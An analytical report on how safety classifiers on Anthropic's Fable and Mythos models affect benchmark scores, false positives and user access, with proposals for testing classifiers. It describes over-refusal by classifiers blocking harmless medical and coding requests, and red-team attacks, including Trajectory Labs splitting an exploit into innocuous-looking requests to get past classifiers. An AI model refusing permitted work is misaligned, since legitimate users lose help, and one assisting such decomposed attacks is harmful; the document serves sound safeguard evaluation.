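The product page for Fable 5.2 is clearer, because Anthropic states under the table that its models' scores are with safeguards on unless otherwise noted. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, the page lists scores for both versions, 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. It gives no fallback rates, so readers can't tell whether the gap is small because the classifiers rarely fired or because the fallback models did nearly as well.

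In the three rows that give a score for Mythos 5.2 but not Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5's score is not a reliable guide to what a Fable subscriber would get. Fable 5.2 sends flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, and neither model is in the table. Opus 5.5's scores in these rows are also marked "without safeguards". A subscriber would have to find the older models' results elsewhere, then allow for those models' own safeguards.

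One of the three rows, CyScenarioBench, can't be used to compare companies because, according to a footnote, each company's scores come from different tasks. In that row, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%. The GPT-6 Cyber score also appears in a column headed GPT-6 Astra, which is a different model.

Commentators often use one name for both versions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls the model Mythos by default and mentions Fable only where the difference matters. This is reasonable in a discussion of risk. But Mowshowitz also quotes a biology exercise in which 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. A biologist who bought Fable 5.2 after reading that would probably get Opus 5 instead for much of the same work.

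### SecureBio's labelled versions

SecureBio's December report on GPT-6.2 Astra is a good example of clear labelling, because the group named the safeguards on each version it tested. These are the results for requests to help get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening:

| Version | Biology classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| "Railfree", with the model's own biology safeguards also removed | Off | 0% |
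| First version with classifiers off | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated version with classifiers off | Off | 100% |
| Three versions with full production safeguards | On | 100% |

The label "safeguards off" can be too vague. Two versions of the model had the same underlying weights and their classifiers off, but the railfree version refused almost nothing while the updated version refused everything. SecureBio used the railfree version to measure what the model could do, and it scored 69.8% on the screening task. The updated version's refusals would have hidden that ability.

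SecureBio also gives "refusal-corrected" scores, which leave out any question the model refused. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the versions scored between about 59% and 62%, compared with 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio points out that these scores don't measure the help available to users under production safeguards. They are therefore useful to a risk analyst, but a virologist choosing an assistant can ignore them.

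### How a deployed score goes out of date

A safeguards-off score stays valid as long as the weights and the test stay the same. In September, Anthropic could therefore reuse Mythos 5's June result on Firefox, 221 working exploits in 250 attempts, as a baseline for the new model. A score for the deployed model can go out of date at any time, because the developer can change the classifiers.

The deployed scores in Fable 5's June card apply to a version that the public could use for about three days. After its June suspension, the model came back in July with a stricter cyber classifier, which probably lowered some of the scores, as Mercor's second test suggests. The narrower biology classifier in August may have changed others.

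Changing the fallback model can also make a published score out of date. At launch, blocked biology requests went to Opus 4.8, which scored 80.4% on the BioMysteryBench problems that human experts could solve. Anthropic later switched biology requests to Opus 5, which scored 91.4% on those problems, slightly above Mythos 5's 90.1% in the same round of tests. If Opus 5's own safeguards don't interfere, a biologist could now do as well after a fallback as with Mythos 5, at least on this benchmark. Fable 5's June score would then be about 11 points too low, even though its weights haven't changed.

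These changes also affect indexes that combine many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI. Suppose an index averages ten benchmarks, two of them in blocked fields. The underlying model scores 80% on each of the ten, and the fallback model scores 50% on each of those two. The index is 80 with safeguards off and 74 for the public product. If the developer then stops blocking one of the two fields, the product's score rises to 77, and a chart of the index would show progress even though nobody had trained a better model.

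Epoch's index uses a statistical model rather than a simple average, but changes in its inputs can affect it in the same way. An index can also mislead if it mixes scores from different models. If it takes Fable's coding scores from outside testers and fills the gaps in biology and cybersecurity with Mythos scores, its result describes a nonexistent model that is as widely available as Fable and as capable as Mythos.

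Which scores an index should use depends on its purpose. Anthropic calculates its own version, the Anthropic ECI, partly to check whether AI is speeding up the company's research. Scores measured with safeguards off suit that purpose, because changes to the public classifiers would distort the trend. An index meant to help people choose a product should use dated scores from the deployed models and replace them when the classifiers or fallback models change.

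## Reducing false positives and checking that protection holds

When Fable 5's classifiers block a patient's question about a lab result, the remedy is a more accurate classifier. But Anthropic intends them to block a virologist's plan for an experiment, so the virologist needs a way to show Anthropic who they are. Either remedy could also let more harmful requests through, so a developer has to measure how many harmful requests its classifiers still block, as well as how many legitimate ones they stop blocking.

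### The August biology update

Anthropic told Axios at launch that it expected harmless fallbacks to become less common as testing continued. Its biggest reported reduction came in August, when Anthropic updated the biology classifier in five steps:

1. It rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution, describing harmless uses in detail so that the classifier would leave them alone.
2. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes.
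3. It produced new training data based on the revised rules.
4. It retrained the classifier on that data.
5. It checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggered for harmful and dual-use research content while allowing more harmless uses.

The update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. It mainly helps people whose questions the classifiers were not meant to catch, such as patients asking about lab results. Doctors can also get more help with clinical tasks. It does little for professional biologists, since questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

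Some everyday questions may still trigger the classifier. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the blocks had become a running joke and quotes one observer's quip that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

An 85% cut in fallbacks is not necessarily an 85% cut in the false-positive rate, because fallbacks include correct blocks. In this invented example, the old classifier blocks 1,000 biology requests, and two possible replacements each block 150 of them:

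| Classifier | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| New, more accurate | 55 | 95 | 150 |
| New, merely less strict | 135 | 15 | 150 |

Both replacement classifiers cut fallbacks by 85%. The more accurate one removes 94% of the false positives and misses 5 harmful requests that the old classifier caught, while the less strict one misses 85 such requests.

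Anthropic's fifth step makes a loss that large very unlikely, but the company's post doesn't include the share of harmful requests the new classifier catches. "Generally" could mean that it catches as many as before or that it misses a few more.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that a classifier for nuclear weapons queries caught 94.8% of the harmful examples in a preliminary test and produced no false positives. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, so the other 3.8% were all harmful examples it missed. Those misses made up 5.2% of the harmful examples, which means about 73% of the test must have been harmful. Only about a quarter of the examples could have produced a false positive, and all of them were synthetic. The result is encouraging, but it's weak evidence that the classifier would never block a nuclear engineering student.

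### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Axios reported that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions. This figure is almost certainly the August reduction, not a further one, because Anthropic describes the biological safeguards in its September system card as the same ones it deployed with Fable 5.

The new improvements were in cybersecurity and came partly from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks looking for them in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more useful to attackers because defenders usually have the source code. Anthropic also reduced blocks on work that the rules already allowed, such as fixing known flaws and responding to a break-in.

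The 60% reduction in cybersecurity interventions probably reflects both changes. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* gives the baseline as the previous Fable 5 safeguards, presumably the stricter July ones. For example, if the July classifier had raised interventions from 10 to 15 per 100 sessions, a 60% cut would bring them to 6, only 40% below the June level.

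The September card gives better evidence than this average, because Anthropic tested several models on the same harmful and harmless cybersecurity requests:

| Requests | Result for Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Harmful or high-risk cyber work | Classifiers reached the top of the scale |
| Defensive searches for flaws in source code | Fewer blocks than Fable 5, about as many as Opus 5 |
| Defensive coding, such as fixing known flaws | Far fewer blocks than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 |

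These results suggest that Anthropic reduced blocks on defensive work without losing much protection. But if the classifiers reach the maximum score on a test, it can't measure how they would handle harder cases. Anthropic also drew the vulnerability-finding requests from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, so the test may leave out the kinds of request that probes tend to miss. The defensive coding sessions came from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, who may have been doing simpler work than people who choose Fable.

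Tests with active attackers help fill the first gap. In one of Anthropic's tests, a language model without the usual safeguards tries to get Fable to complete a harmful task, such as encrypting a victim's files for ransom. The attacking model can send up to 400 requests, and when the classifiers block one, it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A program then checks whether the attack worked. In this test, Fable 5.1 was about as hard to misuse as Fable 5.

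Outside testers also had little success. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. An automated attacker from another company, Gray Swan, got useful information on only 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use queries.

Trajectory Labs found one way around the classifiers. Its testers split an attack into requests that were each defensive or educational, without revealing the overall goal to Fable 5.1. In four sessions they ended up with a working exploit, but only after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results by themselves. Blocking the individual requests would also block a lot of ordinary teaching and bug fixing.

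The model's trained refusals weakened slightly in the same release. Without classifiers or a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.7% of harmful test requests, down from 96.9% for Fable 5. With the claude.ai system prompt, both models scored about 99.5%. Most of the shortfall relative to Opus 5 involved illegal drugs, where the model often discouraged use but gave too much practical detail. A cyberattack classifier doesn't block such answers, so a developer should test trained refusals separately whenever it updates the model.

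Users whose requests keep getting blocked can switch to an Opus model, but whether this helps depends on their field. According to Anthropic's help page, both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 allow searches for flaws in source code. Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's and, like Fable 5, sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. A virologist without special access is therefore likely to get an answer from Opus 5 whether they choose Fable 5 or Opus 5.5.

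It is harder to tell how much Fable 5.2 has improved. Anthropic warns on the model's product page that "many queries" in cybersecurity and biology still go to Opus models, but gives no false-positive or fallback rate to compare with the earlier versions.

### Using evidence about the person

For professionals whose work the rules deliberately block, the developer needs evidence from outside the request, such as the account's history. Anthropic says it is refining the safeguards on Opus 5 and 5.5 partly by considering "trust signals", though its help page doesn't list them. They might include an account's age or how often it has triggered a classifier.

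A short calculation shows why account history helps. Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests from ordinary accounts is harmful, compared with 1 in a million from accounts with a long, clean record. An account of each kind asks Claude to scan a server, a request that is 50 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones.

- From an ordinary account, the chance that the request is harmful is about 50 in 10,000, or 1 in 200.
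- From the account with a clean record, it is about 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000.

With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the developer should block the first request and allow the second, even though the wording is identical.

An attacker can build up a clean record or take over someone else's account, so an account's history can justify only limited trust. Relying on history also puts new customers at a disadvantage. History can count against a user too, as it does for accounts that OpenAI flags as potentially high-risk.

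Trusted access relies on vetting, which gives stronger evidence. Anthropic has two such programmes, and it also sells a security product that gives customers some of Mythos's abilities without direct access to the model:

| Route | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Verification Program | Approved security teams | Advanced cyber capabilities on several models, including Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 |
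| Life Sciences Verification Program | Verified life sciences organisations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards, for internal research and development |
| Claude Security | All Claude Enterprise customers | Mythos 5.1 scans their code and suggests fixes for a person to review |

Approval doesn't lift every restriction. Anthropic's September card lists high-risk dual-use work, such as penetration testing, as blocked only "at general access", but it makes no such exception for prohibited uses such as ransomware.

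In early September, Anthropic was still planning to add Mythos 5.1 to the cyber programme. By November, security teams could apply to use Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

These programmes leave out many legitimate users. According to the help page, life sciences organisations can apply, which does little to help independent researchers or students whose universities haven't joined. That programme covers internal research and development, so a company that wants to build a biology assistant for other laboratories may not qualify either. The help page also lists no programme for people affected by the restrictions on frontier AI development.

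Vetting is also a poor remedy for plain mistakes, which are better fixed by improving the classifier. A programmer whose routine debugging triggers the cyber classifier shouldn't have to prove they are a security professional, since the rules already allow debugging.

OpenAI invites some users to apply for trusted access after repeated flags. This is sensible because it reaches people whose requests trigger the safeguards, some of whom may not know the programme exists.

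### Reviewing conversations instead of blocking them

A developer can also let a suspicious request through and review the conversation afterwards. This suits low-risk dual-use requests, which a classifier might otherwise block only because a few of them are part of something more harmful.

The self-assessment method that Zhang and colleagues described in October 2026 caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations on Fable 5 and 94% of the high-priority ones, both at a false-positive rate of 1%.

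If a million conversations include 100 harmful ones, the method would flag about 78 of those and about 10,000 harmless ones. That is manageable because a stronger classifier can check the flagged conversations and pass only the most worrying ones to a person. If it clears 99% of the false flags, reviewers see about 100 harmless conversations and up to 78 harmful ones, and the users who were wrongly flagged never notice.

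If every flag caused a block instead, the system would interrupt 10,000 harmless conversations to stop 78 harmful ones. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that a refusal rate of 0.38% had already made an earlier Anthropic system less practical to deploy. The two rates measure slightly different things, but 1% is more than twice as high, and these blocks would add to those from the existing classifiers.

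The main drawback of review is that the user already has the answer by the time anyone reads the conversation. A criminal who needs weeks of help to break into a company's network may still lose access before succeeding, but one complete answer about making a pathogen could lead to harm before anyone reviews it. Review is therefore a safer replacement for some blocks in cybersecurity than for the strictest blocks in biology.

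Besides sparing harmless users, review can cover several conversations, so it is more likely than blocking to catch someone who splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces, as Trajectory Labs did. Unlike blocking, it also gives an attacker no immediate signal about which wording to change.

### Keeping data to find mistakes

Anthropic keeps Fable data for 30 days, which lets people or other AI systems review blocked requests, such as a question about a blood test, to help improve the classifier. The company's stated reasons for keeping the data include reducing false positives and catching new jailbreaks and abuse spread over many requests, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

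This is a real problem for a hospital or law firm that has promised to keep its clients' information confidential, as it was for the ARC Prize Foundation with its private test questions. Forrester adds that Anthropic keeps some data for longer than 30 days, and that customers may now have to consider safety monitoring and possible government visibility together. Forrester bases its concern partly on a White House framework for sharing frontier models with the government before release, which doesn't show that the government can read customers' conversations.

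Anthropic is developing an alternative to retaining prompts and responses, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. With it, the data stays in the customer's own infrastructure, where automated monitoring checks it. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without the usual retention.

This could solve much of the privacy problem, but it might also make false positives harder to find. If Anthropic's staff can't read the blocked requests, they may have to rely on customers to report mistakes. Anthropic's apps have a "Send feedback" option for this, but people who quietly switch to another product don't use it.

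### Testing the old and new classifiers on the same requests

Before replacing a classifier, a developer should run the old and new versions on the same requests and publish both error rates for each field. An outside auditor can run the same test if the developer provides access to both versions.

Neither classifier should have seen the requests in training, and experts should label them before anyone knows the results. Legitimate professional requests that the rules deliberately block should go in a separate set, because counting them as either harmless or harmful would distort the error rates. Both classifiers should run at the thresholds that will be used in deployment.

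Here is what the results might look like, with invented numbers:

| Requests | Blocked by old classifier | Blocked by new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 harmless, biology | 1,200 (60%) | 100 (5%) |
| 500 harmful, biology | 495 (99%) | 480 (96%) |
| 2,000 harmless, cybersecurity | 100 (5%) | 40 (2%) |
| 500 harmful, cybersecurity | 490 (98%) | 490 (98%) |

The new classifier is clearly better in cybersecurity, where it blocks fewer harmless requests and just as many harmful ones. The biology result is more concerning because, although the false-positive rate falls from 60% to 5%, the number of harmful requests missed rises from 5 to 20. The share of harmful requests blocked drops only from 99% to 96%, but four times as many get through. Combining the two fields would partly hide this, because total misses would only double, from 15 to 30 out of 1,000.

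Testing both classifiers on the same requests also shows where they disagree. For example, the new one might miss 17 harmful biology requests that the old one caught, and catch 2 that the old one missed. If the two were equally good at catching these requests, a split at least this uneven would happen less than one time in a thousand, so the new one is probably worse. The developer can read the 17 requests to look for the reason. If most present weapons work as a clinical question, the new rules for clinical questions are probably too loose.

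The developer should also check whether the new classifier is more accurate or just less strict, by lowering its threshold until it again catches 495 of the 500 harmful biology requests. If it then blocks 12% of the harmless ones, it is still much better than the old classifier, which blocked 60% while catching the same number. The developer can then choose between blocking 12% of harmless requests with no extra misses and blocking 5% while missing 15 more harmful ones. For biological weapons, the first option may well be better.

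Developers need to test with active attacks, like the ones Anthropic ran on Fable 5.1, as well as fixed sets of requests, because real attackers change their wording after a block. To avoid publishing dangerous prompts, a developer can release only the number of requests in each set and the number blocked, and let a trusted auditor inspect the prompts. Such access is feasible, since the US testers at CAISI have already examined both the old and new versions of Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

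The developer also has to check that the classifier is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges during that period. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

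Because Anthropic had kept the conversations, it could later search them with Claude Sonnet 5. Staff read 62 that looked high-risk and found no case in which the model had given an attacker usable help.

Comparing two classifiers in a laboratory would not have revealed this problem. The developer can catch it by sending a few known harmful requests through every route to the model, including contractors' platforms, and confirming that the system blocks and logs each one. The developer should repeat this test regularly, since a change in settings can switch off a classifier even when nobody has changed the classifier itself.
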